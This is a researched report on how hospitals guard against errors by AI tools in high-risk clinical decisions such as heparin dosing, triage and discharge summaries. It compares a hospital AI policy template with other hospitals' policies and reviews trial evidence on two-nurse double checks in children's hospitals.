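# Double-check workflows and "do not use" rules for AI in high-risk clinical decisions

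## How AI enters clinical decisions, and two ways to guard against its errors

Hospitals use two main kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care. A prediction tool takes data from a patient's record and returns a score or a rank, such as the chance that the patient will develop sepsis. A language model responds to a prompt with text, such as a suggested diagnosis, dose or discharge summary. Both make mistakes, some of which can injure a patient before anyone notices. To guard against these mistakes, hospitals either require a person to check the output against the patient's record or another original source before anyone acts on it, or forbid AI for the task.

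Use has grown faster than forecasters expected. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI (the class of systems that includes language models) in 2024, and projected about half by the end of 2025. The actual share in 2025 was 77%, according to Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to an American Hospital Association survey, and 81% of those hospitals used AI of some kind. These are some of the uses closest to patient care:

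| Use of AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Drafting visit notes from recorded conversations | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' health risks | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Writing discharge summaries | 34% |
| Summarising charts for nursing handoffs | 33% |

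The survey closed in October 2025, so current figures are probably higher. Polls of clinicians show a similar pattern. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of US physicians now use AI daily, increasingly for clinical questions as well as paperwork, based on a survey by the physician network Doximity. In a Philips poll of 202 professionals, summarised in TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness*, 45% used AI to suggest diagnoses and 44% to spot dangerous drug combinations. These companies all sell to the health sector and the Philips sample is small, so the percentages are rough. The Philips poll also found that 72% turned to personal AI tools when their employer's tools fell short, which matters for the rest of this section because a hospital can hardly enforce a check or a ban on software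 it does not know its staff are using.

### One medication order, from prescriber to patient

Errors can enter at several stages when a hospital gives a patient heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dose depends on body weight. Too much can cause bleeding and too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot, so a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), uses heparin as an example of a high-risk drug. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency whose conditions most US hospitals must meet, describes five stages of the medication process in its *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015): ordering, transcribing and verifying, dispensing and delivering, administering, and monitoring.

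A physician starts by choosing the drug, dose, frequency and route. If the dose depends on weight, the order must also include the weight. CMS tells hospitals to choose one way of recording it because mixed units can cause mistakes. A weight in pounds read as kilograms makes the dose 2.2 times too high. AI is already used at this stage. Epic, the leading vendor of electronic health records in the United States, released a feature in February 2026 that drafts the clinician's note from the conversation in the room and queues up orders. Oracle (2026) announced a similar product that drafts laboratory, imaging and prescription orders. A practitioner must turn a draft into an order before a nurse can give the drug.

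Except in emergencies, a pharmacist then reviews the order before the pharmacy releases the first dose. The pharmacist checks for interactions, allergies, duplicate drugs and doses that do not suit the patient. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* lists kidney function, age and weight among the facts a pharmacist considers. HLTH (2026), a health-technology events company, reported that an AI agent at Advocate Health, a large hospital system, now condenses the patient's history, medications and progress notes into a summary for the pharmacist doing this review. The summary gives the pharmacist less to read, but a pharmacist who relies on it alone will miss anything the agent left out.

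Many hospitals let their record systems approve certain drug orders without a pharmacist's review, a practice known as autoverification. The share of hospitals reporting such a tool rose from 51.6% in 2016 to 73.4% in 2023, according to *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification* in Becker's Hospital Review. These figures don't measure how many orders go through the tool. AI-assisted versions were still in pilots when the American Pharmacists Association published *No longer a distant concept, AI is in health-system pharmacy*.

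Next the pharmacy prepares and labels the heparin. Before giving it, a nurse confirms the "five rights": right patient, medication, dose, route and time. A barcode scanner matches the drug to the patient's wristband and record, and a smart infusion pump guards against rates outside set limits. Even so, *Medication Administration Errors* (MacDowell, Cabri and Davis, 2021) cites a review of 91 observation studies with median error rates of 8% to 25% at this stage, so the unaided human process is not a gold standard for judging AI.

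The scanner checks only whether the bag matches the order. If a physician accepts a wrong AI-suggested dose, that dose becomes the order, and every later step that tests for a match will pass it. CMS likewise notes that staff can follow the five rights strictly while an earlier prescribing error goes through. Only someone who checks the order against the patient's weight, the laboratory results or a drug reference has a good chance of catching the error. Blood tests of clotting give a last warning, but only after the patient has started receiving the drug.

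AI can therefore play four roles along this path. It can suggest a dose, draft the order, rank patients by risk so that staff see some sooner, or release an order with no person in between. The last role leaves much less human work between the AI's output and the patient.

### A diagnosis and a discharge

AI plays the same roles in emergency departments and radiology. When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a triage nurse rates how urgent the case is, and a prediction tool can rank the patients waiting. The main danger is under-triage, or rating a patient as less urgent than they are, because that patient then waits longer for care. Later, a physician takes a history, examines the patient and orders tests, and a language model may suggest a diagnosis from the findings. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, generative AI drafts radiology reports for physicians to review, according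 to Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses*.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires a discharge summary to cover the outcome of the stay, where the patient goes next and the follow-up care. A language model can draft all of it from the chart. If the draft leaves a drug off the medication list, the next doctor may not continue it.

### Review and prohibition

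When hospitals use human review to guard against AI errors, a person checks the AI output against a source document, meaning an original record such as the chart, a laboratory result, a measured weight or a drug reference. Reading a draft and finding it sensible is a weaker check, because fluent text can be wrong and a plausible dose can belong to a different patient.

Prohibitions can be categorical or conditional. A categorical prohibition forbids AI for a task regardless of any added review. For example, a hospital could rule that no language model may draft a chemotherapy order, even if an oncologist and two pharmacists would read it. A conditional prohibition forbids AI for a task unless a named approval or human review is in place. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has a conditional rule for autoverification. Its *Medication Dispensing* bars a blanket practice of letting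 software verify selected drugs, but allows exceptions where waiting for a pharmacist could harm the patient or where a licensed practitioner controls the ordering, preparation and giving of the drug.

A conditional prohibition can look identical to a review requirement. "No AI dose without a pharmacist's check" and "a pharmacist must check every AI dose" have the same effect when a pharmacist is available. When no pharmacist is free, the prohibition means staff have to work without the AI until one is, but under a loosely written review requirement, someone may use the dose and plan to have it checked afterwards.

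Technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other health systems still will not deploy AI for some uses, according to *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy* (Bruce, 2026). However, in TechTarget's *Survey: GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption*, only 27% of 355 clinicians said their organisation had published a policy on generative AI.

### What counts as a check

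In an independent double check, two people separately work out or verify the same thing, then compare results. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that studies drug errors, gives a chemotherapy example in *Independent Double Checks*. A pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order, without using the pharmacist's figure, and compares the answer with the syringe.

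A primed check is a second check by someone who has already seen or been told the first answer. In ISMP's example, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, tells a colleague that this is 5 units of insulin, and asks for a check. The colleague then expects to see 5 units. Many clinicians don't see this as a fault. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which three-quarters of practitioners preferred to do the check together.

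ISMP's explanation of why independent checks help also applies well to AI. Some errors, such as a slip in arithmetic, start with one person, and a second person working alone will rarely make the same slip. Other errors come from the surroundings, such as a confusing label. Double checks catch fewer of those, even when both people work separately, because both are looking at the same label. A wrong AI-suggested dose on a shared screen is like the confusing label, because everyone who looks at the screen sees the same wrong number.

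Review of AI output is usually a primed check, because the clinician sees the AI's answer before deciding whether to accept it. For an independent check, the clinician would have to work out the dose or diagnosis before looking at the AI's answer, which would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Priming is worse when people trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The patient-safety organisation ECRI asked several chatbots whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode, a pad that carries current out of the body during surgery, over a patient's shoulder blade. Several answered yes, although that position can raise the risk of burns, as Arnett reported in the trade magazine *24×7*. A nurse who followed that confident answer without checking the device's instructions would be showing automation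 bias.

An attestation is a clinician's signed statement that they have reviewed a document or decision and take responsibility for it. Oracle's process for AI-drafted hospital notes relies on one. The clinician reviews the draft, edits it and signs. The signature establishes who is responsible, but it is poor evidence that the clinician compared the draft with anything. ISMP warns of the same problem with double checks, which some staff treat as a second signature to collect.

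Software can also impose a hard stop, which blocks an order until someone changes it or an authorised person releases it. For example, an ordering system may not accept a heparin order without the patient's weight. Alerts are less restrictive. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a system with graded responses: a reminder that the physician may ignore, a warning that the physician must obey or answer with a written reason, and a mandatory level above both. ISMP counts hard stops among the stronger safeguards and manual double checks among the weaker ones, because a hard stop does not depend on a tired person's attention.

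Any of these can lead to escalation, which means passing a case from the AI or a junior clinician to someone with more authority or expertise. For example, a pharmacist who cannot make sense of the heparin dose calls the prescriber, and CMS expects the two of them to settle the question before the pharmacy dispenses the drug.

### Four questions to put to each case

Safeguards should depend on how severe the harm from an error could be and whether it can be undone. A clumsy sentence in a message to a patient only needs correcting. An overdose of heparin can cause a serious bleed, though blood tests may reveal the problem early enough to limit the harm. ISMP would reserve independent double checks for selected high-risk points, such as intravenous opioids, insulin, heparin and chemotherapy, because staff who must double-check everything run out of time to do it properly. The harm AI could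 cause also has to be weighed against the harm that could follow from banning it, since people would then do the task, and they make errors too.

A pharmacist may have several minutes to check a routine order, while a team treating a collapsing patient may have no time to check. This difference can affect whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats decision-support software as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that a 2016 statute exempts such software if it meets four criteria. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, software for time-critical decisions may fail this criterion because clinicians lack the time for that review, according to the research-training provider CITI Program. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision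 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA left open when a decision becomes time-critical.

Hospitals have faced the same trade-off without AI. When Providence Portland Medical Center in Oregon moved to electronic records, most emergency department orders bypassed the pharmacist. This got drugs to patients quickly but removed one chance to catch errors, according to *Impact of restricting medication auto-verification on patient safety in the emergency department* (2026).

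Some AI outputs are easier to check against a source document than others. A reviewer can check a heparin dose with a few lines of arithmetic, using the patient's weight, a laboratory result and a drug reference. A summary is harder to check, because a reviewer can quickly spot an invented drug by looking at the chart but has to read the whole chart to find a missing one. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher in Munich, told Arnett that omissions worry him more than inventions, since a report that leaves out a lung nodule still reads well. When he and colleagues had a language model simplify cancer patients' scan reports, radiologists found factual errors in 6% and clinically relevant omissions in 7%. If a tool forecasts that a patient will die within six months, a reviewer can confirm that it used the right age and test results, but nothing in today's chart can prove the forecast wrong.

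Boston Children's Hospital tells its staff that language model outputs are informational and that the clinician bears all responsibility for care decisions. Similarly, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a responsible practitioner to date, time and authenticate standing orders and protocols. These rules establish whom to ask after an error, but a signature cannot show whether that person had the time, records and authority to overrule the software. If a patient cannot decide about treatment, a surrogate decides on the patient's behalf and has to live with a choice that an AI output may have shaped, perhaps without the surrogate's knowledge.

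## What a hospital's written AI policy requires and forbids

In August 2026 the Kansas Health Institute (KHI), a nonprofit research and education organisation in Topeka, published an AI policy template that hospitals can fill in and adopt. KHI's *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) has 19 core sections and five modules for particular uses, such as drafting notes, reading scans and predicting which patients will get worse. Most of its rules are checkboxes, so a hospital can adopt the template and leave many of them out. KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) recommends a minimum set of boxes to tick.

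### Risk tiers and permitted tools

The template sorts uses of AI into three tiers. Tier A covers direct patient care, clinical decisions, work with identifiable patient data and anything else that could directly affect safety or legal rights. Heparin dose suggestions, sepsis predictions and radiology flags all belong in this tier. Tier B covers operations such as staff scheduling, and Tier C covers internal drafting without patient data. KHI advises hospitals to put borderline tasks in the higher tier.

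A separate scale rates the security of each tool. A Level 1 tool needs encryption, multifactor login, human approval of every output and a business associate agreement, the contract that US privacy law requires before a vendor handles patient data. Level 2 tools have confirmed privacy practices but may not receive patient data. Level 3 includes consumer chatbots. A matrix combines the two scales:

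| Security of the tool | Tasks staff may use it for |
| --- | --- |
| Level 1 | Tiers A, B and C |
| Level 2 | Tiers B and C |
| Level 3 | Tier C only |

A physician's own paid ChatGPT account counts as Level 3 because the hospital has no contract with the vendor. So the matrix forbids the physician to ask it for a heparin dose, even if the question doesn't name the patient.

This works as a categorical ban on tools rather than tasks, mostly for data security. A secure tool can still get a dose wrong, and another Tier A control addresses accuracy by requiring clinical validation before a hospital deploys the tool. KHI concedes that many small rural hospitals can't run their own validation studies. It tells them to ask the vendor whether anyone has tested the tool on patients like theirs, and to record the answer even if it is "not tested".

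### Review by someone who could do the task alone

A licensed clinician must review every output of a Tier A tool before it influences care. The template also requires staff to apply independent judgement, but it doesn't specify what they should compare the output with or require them to form a view before seeing it. A physician who accepts a suggested heparin dose because it looks plausible, without looking up the patient's weight, has arguably complied, even though this check is weak and primed by the suggestion.

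Some tools make the rule hard to follow literally. Software that moves a scan down the radiologist's worklist has already delayed the reading by the time the radiologist opens the scan. A model that scores every inpatient for deterioration produces more scores than anyone could review, so in practice staff respond to the alerts and may never look at the patients the model wrongly scored as safe. Under the module on alerts, clinicians can override the software without penalty or a written reason, and the chief medical officer periodically reviews the overrides. If overrides are frequent, the alert may be badly set. A rate near zero also deserves attention, because staff may be accepting whatever appears.

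The template also limits AI use for Tier A tasks to staff who can do the underlying task without it. KHI reasons that people who cannot evaluate an output cannot oversee it. In the companion's example, a resident should be able to read a basic chest X-ray alone before relying on radiology AI. By the same logic, a physician should be able to work out a weight-based heparin dose by hand before using a tool that suggests one. The rule fits risk scores less well. Clinicians don't calculate a sepsis model's output in their heads, so the "underlying task" would have to mean recognising sepsis at the bedside.

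This may be the template's best protection against automation bias, but the companion's recommended minimum omits it. That minimum only bars AI from replacing clinical competence and holds supervising physicians responsible for their trainees' AI-assisted work. The template also has no provision for retesting anyone's unaided skills, which can fade when software does the task every day. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reported that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

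### Prohibited "without specific approval"

Section 8.2 of the template lists what AI may not do without specific approval. Two entries concern clinical decisions: "Autonomous clinical diagnosis, prescription or treatment orders without attending physician review and approval" and "Automated patient triage or prioritization without real-time clinical oversight".

Each of these prohibitions applies only when there is no physician review and no specific approval. An AI-drafted heparin order, for example, falls outside the ban if the attending physician reviews and approves it. Section 8.2 doesn't identify who can give specific approval or what evidence they would need.

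KHI may have meant the physician's sign-off to be the specific approval, in which case the heading adds nothing. The list is drafted loosely enough to allow that reading, since it also includes typing patient records into public chatbots, which the template's definitions prohibit in all circumstances. A hospital that approved unreviewed orders would also break the Tier A rule that a clinician reviews every output.

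The radiology module supports the more permissive interpretation. An optional rule requires physicians to hold a specific clinical privilege, or formal permission from the hospital, to use AI that reads images autonomously. KHI strongly recommends this rule wherever software issues even a preliminary reading without a radiologist's review, so it evidently expects some hospitals to have such tools. A hospital that wants a firm ban on unreviewed orders should delete "without specific approval" from its version, and one that wants exceptions should say who can approve them.

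The template is stricter about paperwork. A clinician must review and sign every AI-drafted note before it enters the record, and a person must review every AI-suggested billing code, regardless of the tool's confidence level, before it goes to Medicare or Medicaid. False claims to those programmes can bring civil penalties and triple damages, which probably explains why the template is strict here. Neither the template nor the companion has a clause on children's doses or end-of-life care, so a hospital that wanted one would have to add it on the blank line marked "Other".

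### What the standard chart statement proves

KHI supplies sample wording for staff to put in the medical record when they use a Tier A tool. The wording describes what the AI did and states that the decision "was made independently by the attending physician based on full clinical assessment" and that the AI output was one input among several.

The physician's statement does not prove that any review took place. A physician who recalculated the heparin dose from the patient's weight and one who just clicked "accept" would leave identical statements. The statement also does not record whether the physician worked out an answer before seeing the AI's. Its wording nearly contradicts itself, because a physician who used the AI's output as an input did not decide independently of it.

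The companion includes a plainer version, in which the responsible licensed clinician made the final decision. This is a weaker claim, and a signature can support it. Both versions mark the chart as AI-assisted, so that investigators can find the case later.

Evidence of an actual check would have to be more specific. For heparin, the physician could record the patient's weight and the laboratory result used to choose the dose, or enter a dose before the AI's suggestion appears. A system log could show whether the physician opened the laboratory results before signing. It can't show whether the physician thought about them, but opening the results is harder to do out of habit than entering a stock sentence. KHI wants documentation to match the level of risk, so a hospital could reserve this much detail for a few dangerous drugs.

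### Reporting deadlines and sanctions

When an AI tool may have harmed a patient, staff must file a report immediately and tell the charge nurse and the patient's nurse. The chief nursing officer must be told within one hour. The template doesn't include the prescriber or the pharmacist in these notifications. Hospitals should add them because they would have to correct an overdose. Staff have 24 hours to notify the privacy officer of a suspected data breach, and vendors have 24 hours to report a system failure. The module on alerts also requires a report when staff fail to act on an alert and the patient is harmed.

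These deadlines help only if someone notices that AI was involved. If a physician accepts a wrong dose that an AI tool suggested and signs the order, the case may look like an ordinary prescribing error.

For people who break the policy, the template lists five sanctions:

- verbal counselling and mandatory retraining
- a written warning
- suspension of access to the AI tool
- peer review, in which the medical staff examine a colleague's conduct
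- dismissal or the end of a contract

The compliance officer has 10 business days to decide on corrective action. The template doesn't match offences to sanctions, and KHI warns that a hospital's medical staff bylaws may not yet cover peer review of AI use.

A separate section lists conduct that can lead to dismissal, including putting patient data into consumer chatbots, evading the hospital's security review and using AI to impersonate a clinician. The list does not include accepting a clinical output without reviewing it, although the companion counts this among the most significant risks. A hospital could still punish it as a general breach of the policy, but it would first have to show that the physician skipped the review, and the chart might well contain KHI's sentence stating that the physician did it.

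### How other policies compare

Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) requires a review board to approve each clinical tool separately for each intended use, so a tool approved to summarise charts may not be used to suggest doses without separate approval. Managers then review any tool used in patient care at least quarterly for its first two years. Clinicians may "in no event" use AI to create a record without reviewing it for accuracy and completeness and signing it, but other outputs need validation only "in some cases".

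Nebraska Medicine and its academic partner, the University of Nebraska Medical Center, share an *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026) that bars AI from acting as the final decision-maker and gives patients the right to request human review. It also requires decision-support tools to show their sources where technically feasible, which helps reviewers check outputs against source documents. The policy allows oversight to vary with a tool's risk and performance, so review could become lighter as a tool proves reliable.

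JUCM's *Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), a two-page sample for urgent-care centres from the *Journal of Urgent Care Medicine*, has the firmest wording. It forbids "Using AI to diagnose, prescribe, or generate treatment plans", with no exception for approved cases. But it covers only tools that staff pick up for themselves, such as ChatGPT, and excludes AI built into vendors' products, so a physician could not ask ChatGPT for a dose but could accept one from the clinic's record system. The University of Kentucky's *2025 Guidelines and Recommendations for Generative AI in Clinical Care* (2024) is softer and "advises strongly against" making clinical decisions with tools outside the university's secure systems unless experts oversee them.

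| Policy | Main limit on clinical use | Who must check the output | Most severe sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KHI | No autonomous orders or triage without specific approval | A licensed clinician, for every high-risk output | Dismissal |
| Mount Sinai Health System | Approved uses only | The clinician who signs the record | Immediate dismissal |
| University of Nebraska Medical Center | AI may not make the final decision | Anyone who acts on it | Discipline under staff rules |
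| JUCM | No self-chosen AI for diagnosis, prescribing or treatment plans | Clinicians, before any use | "Corrective action" |
| University of Kentucky | Advice against unapproved tools | Staff with relevant expertise | None stated |

None of the five documents has a categorical ban specific to children's doses, critical triage or end-of-life decisions. The urgent-care wording would cover a child's dose, but only because it covers every prescription. Five documents are too few to show how common such bans are, especially as hospitals keep some rules internal. Kentucky's guidelines, for example, refer to eight policies that can be opened only on its own network. A hospital can also ban a use without a written rule by declining to deploy the tool, as the technology chiefs Bruce interviewed have done.

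### Enforcement and personal accounts

Hospitals can enforce much of a policy by controlling who can use each tool. Under KHI's template, staff need training and written authorisation before they use a Tier A tool. A central register lists every tool the hospital has approved, and staff may not use a tool that isn't on it. KHI recommends quarterly checks, because an outdated register gives a false sense of control. Unlike a hard stop, which blocks an order, these measures restrict the user.

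Audits test whether staff follow the rules once they have access. In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's new certification for responsible use of AI. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), its chief digital officer said the assessor picked a tool from the inventory, asked for the vendor contract, the evaluation data and the risk assessment, and then interviewed people who used it. An emergency nurse described treating the tool's output as one more data point, like a white blood cell count. Such interviews can reveal whether staff follow a tool blindly, which the paperwork would not. But an auditor who starts from the inventory will miss tools that aren't on it, such as a chatbot on a nurse's phone.

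Ayers (2025) argues in *The Case for a Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy in Urgent Care* that bans make this problem worse by pushing staff into secret use, without training or tracking. He cites a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey in which 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work, and a 2023 Salesforce survey in which more than half of those using generative AI at work did so without formal approval. Both surveys cover workers in general and come from companies that sell AI. They also don't isolate the effect of a ban, since people may bring their own tools because their employer has no policy or offers nothing useful. The Philips poll's finding on personal tools is closer to medicine but doesn't isolate that effect either.

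Israel is a more direct case. *Israel blocks hospital AI tools* (Hadar, 2026) reported that after the Health Ministry restricted AI tools in hospitals, physicians and AI experts saw use move to personal devices. They thought the restrictions created new privacy problems and did little to reduce cyber risks. This evidence is testimony. A proper test would count clinicians' use of personal AI before and after a ban and compare it with hospitals that had no ban, which none of these sources did.

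The objection is plausible, and it applies most strongly to bans on all AI. Staff have less reason to evade a ban on one task if they have approved tools for other work and a pharmacist to call about the dose. Ayers himself recommends a policy that allows some uses and forbids others, such as diagnosis and prescribing. But even a narrow ban is hard to enforce. KHI acknowledges that hospitals will struggle to detect unapproved tools through policy alone. It suggests network monitoring and software inventories, but neither would detect AI use on a personal phone with mobile data.

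Rules about personal accounts that focus on privacy can also leave clinical risks unaddressed. Mount Sinai Health System lets employees use outside tools with a supervisor's permission if they enter no sensitive information. A question about a child's dose that omits the child's name could meet that condition, although another part of the policy requires the health system's review board to approve tools for patient care.

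### Guidance and law from outside the hospital

National guidance leaves hospitals to decide which tasks to forbid. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), covers seven areas, including governance, monitoring, bias and training. It advises hospitals to check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and to share safety incidents confidentially with an independent body, but it forbids no clinical task. The certification that followed is voluntary and, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, does not evaluate individual products or appropriate uses, so a hospital could in principle earn it while using AI to suggest children's doses.

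ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* gives a stronger warning but does not call for a ban either. It ranks chatbot misuse first among hazards for 2026, ahead of sudden losses of access to electronic records. It recommends that users verify answers with a knowledgeable source, and that health systems set up governance committees, train clinicians and audit their tools. The ranking reflects expert judgement based on incidents and testing, not a count of injuries. ECRI tested only general chatbots, not products designed for health, as Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* notes, and it tested them before the current models came out. Its findings support KHI's rule against using consumer chatbots for clinical decisions, but provide little evidence about AI built into a hospital's record system.

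The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, has moved towards giving AI more authority as evidence supports it. In June 2026 AMA delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. In October the association released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions, based on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", as Kallur summarised in the *National Law Review*. Physicians should ask what function the AI performs, what evidence shows it can do so and what happens if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable. The framework is not binding, but a hospital could use these questions to decide what "specific approval" in KHI's section 8.2 should require, and keep a ban in place until the evidence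 justified lifting it.

Texas law sets a firmer limit, though for insurers. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes Senate Bill 815 of 2025, which forbids health plans from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", such as a finding that care is not medically necessary. A qualified human reviewer must make that decision, and the state insurance department can audit how plans use AI. The word "partly" makes it harder for an insurer to comply by having someone sign off on a denial that software produced. KHI's section 8.2 has no such wording, so its ban does not cover an AI-generated order that a physician has approved.

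## Two nurses checking one dose in children's hospitals

A hospital that tells clinicians to review every AI output is relying on them to catch its mistakes. For decades, nurses have followed a similar rule, which requires a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first gives them. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces the practice to American hospitals in the 1960s. They borrowed the engineering idea of redundancy, where a spare part takes over if the first one fails, although nobody had tested whether it worked for people giving drugs.

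Hospitals often require double checks for children, whose bodies have less reserve to absorb an error. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts and found that 78% required a double check for every drug given to a child. Some of the best evidence comes from children's hospitals. Johanna Westbrook, of Macquarie University in Sydney, led two of the main studies. She now campaigns to end mandatory double checks, which is a reason to treat her conclusions more cautiously than her data.

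### One nurse against two

In March 2026 Westbrook's team published a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations, giving sets of drugs in which the researchers had planted errors. One nurse checked some sets alone, and both nurses did an independent double check of the others. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the drug sets. In total the nurses had 640 chances to catch an error.

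Independent double checks caught 77.7% of the errors and single checks caught 66.3%. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with two nurses, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1% to 21%, so the true benefit could be very small. Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited. The last column of this table gives the share that two nurses would catch if one nurse's misses had no connection with the other's:

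| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Calculated for fully independent nurses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Both methods probably catch a smaller share of errors on a ward than they did in the simulation. The researchers planted 640 errors across 1,160 doses, whereas a ward nurse may go months without seeing a wrong drug in a syringe, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely find.

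### Why the second nurse adds less than expected

A nurse checking alone missed 33.7% of the errors. If a second nurse missed the same share, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.337 × 0.337, or 11.4%. The real pairs missed 22.3%, about twice as many. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses the same formula to show that two inspectors who each find 70% of defects could find 91% between them, but warns that people who share a task are rarely independent.

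Part of the gap could arise because some errors are hard for both nurses to catch. If half of the planted errors were obvious and half were subtle, and each nurse caught 95% of the obvious ones and 37.6% of the subtle ones, each would still average 66.3%. But the pair would catch only about 80%, because both would tend to miss the same subtle errors. This could happen even if both nurses worked as hard as they would alone.

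The other likely cause is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In older experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled a rope less hard when others joined in. If loafing explained the whole gap in the trial, working in a pair would have to lower each nurse's detection rate from 66.3% to about 53%.

The results by experience help to separate shared blind spots from reduced effort. At worst, shared blind spots make a pair no better than one nurse, because a second nurse who finds nothing new doesn't undo what the first one found. The newer nurses did slightly worse in pairs, which suggests reduced effort, although chance could explain the difference. More direct evidence is that newer nurses detected errors at a 26% higher rate when they checked alone than when they went first in a double check. The experienced nurses' 82.5%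 is close enough to the calculated 86.5% that chance could explain the difference. These comparisons are rough, since they treat both nurses in a pair as equally experienced.

Westbrook reports in an essay that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. This figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance. Together, the pairs caught more errors than nurses working alone.

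Laboratory experiments suggest that loafing depends on whether the second person can see the first person's work. Cymek had people search images for rare targets, much as radiologists search mammograms. She found no sign of loafing when second inspectors couldn't see the first inspector's marks. When second inspectors could see the marks, they spent less time searching than the first inspectors did. Teams found more targets than individuals in both cases.

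It also matters whether people expect their own work to be judged. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested people monitoring an automated system alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only the team to be evaluated each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each did as well as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person. Hospitals could similarly audit a sample of double checks and tell each nurse what he or she missed.

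### How nurses check on a real ward

Westbrook's team had already found, in an observational study published in 2021, that nurses hardly ever did the kind of check that the trial later tested. Observers followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses and included a flow chart of how to do one. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%) and a primed check for 3,296. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

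Where policy required a double check, doing one was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The researchers counted 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses that were not double-checked. These rates are high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the odds of an error could plausibly have been anywhere from about a third lower with a double check to about a fifth higher.

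This study is too weak to support Westbrook's statement that recent large studies confirm double-checking, as nurses practise it, has no safety benefit. The comparison group had only 231 doses, which were not randomly assigned. The sample included 36 independent checks, so the researchers concluded that they couldn't assess whether independent checking works.

Double-checking was linked to fewer errors when it was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy didn't require it. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the others, a statistically significant difference. Almost all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure about the dose. A check that someone asks for may also get more attention than one that happens dozens of times a day.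 But nurses also asked more often when they weren't multitasking, and even after statistical adjustment, those who asked may have been taking more care in other ways.

Vague policies are one reason independent checks are so rare. In England, 63% of the policies that Halligan and colleagues examined required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do it or why it matters. One medication safety officer told them that staff often ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" But the Sydney policy was clear, and nurses still didn't follow it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues' (2026) review of 14 studies, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, also lists practical obstacles: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and no second nurse nearby. Nurses in the 2026 trial also said that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

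Emergencies make the problem worse. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, but they caught none. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error.

### Nursing time, and a unit that stopped double-checking

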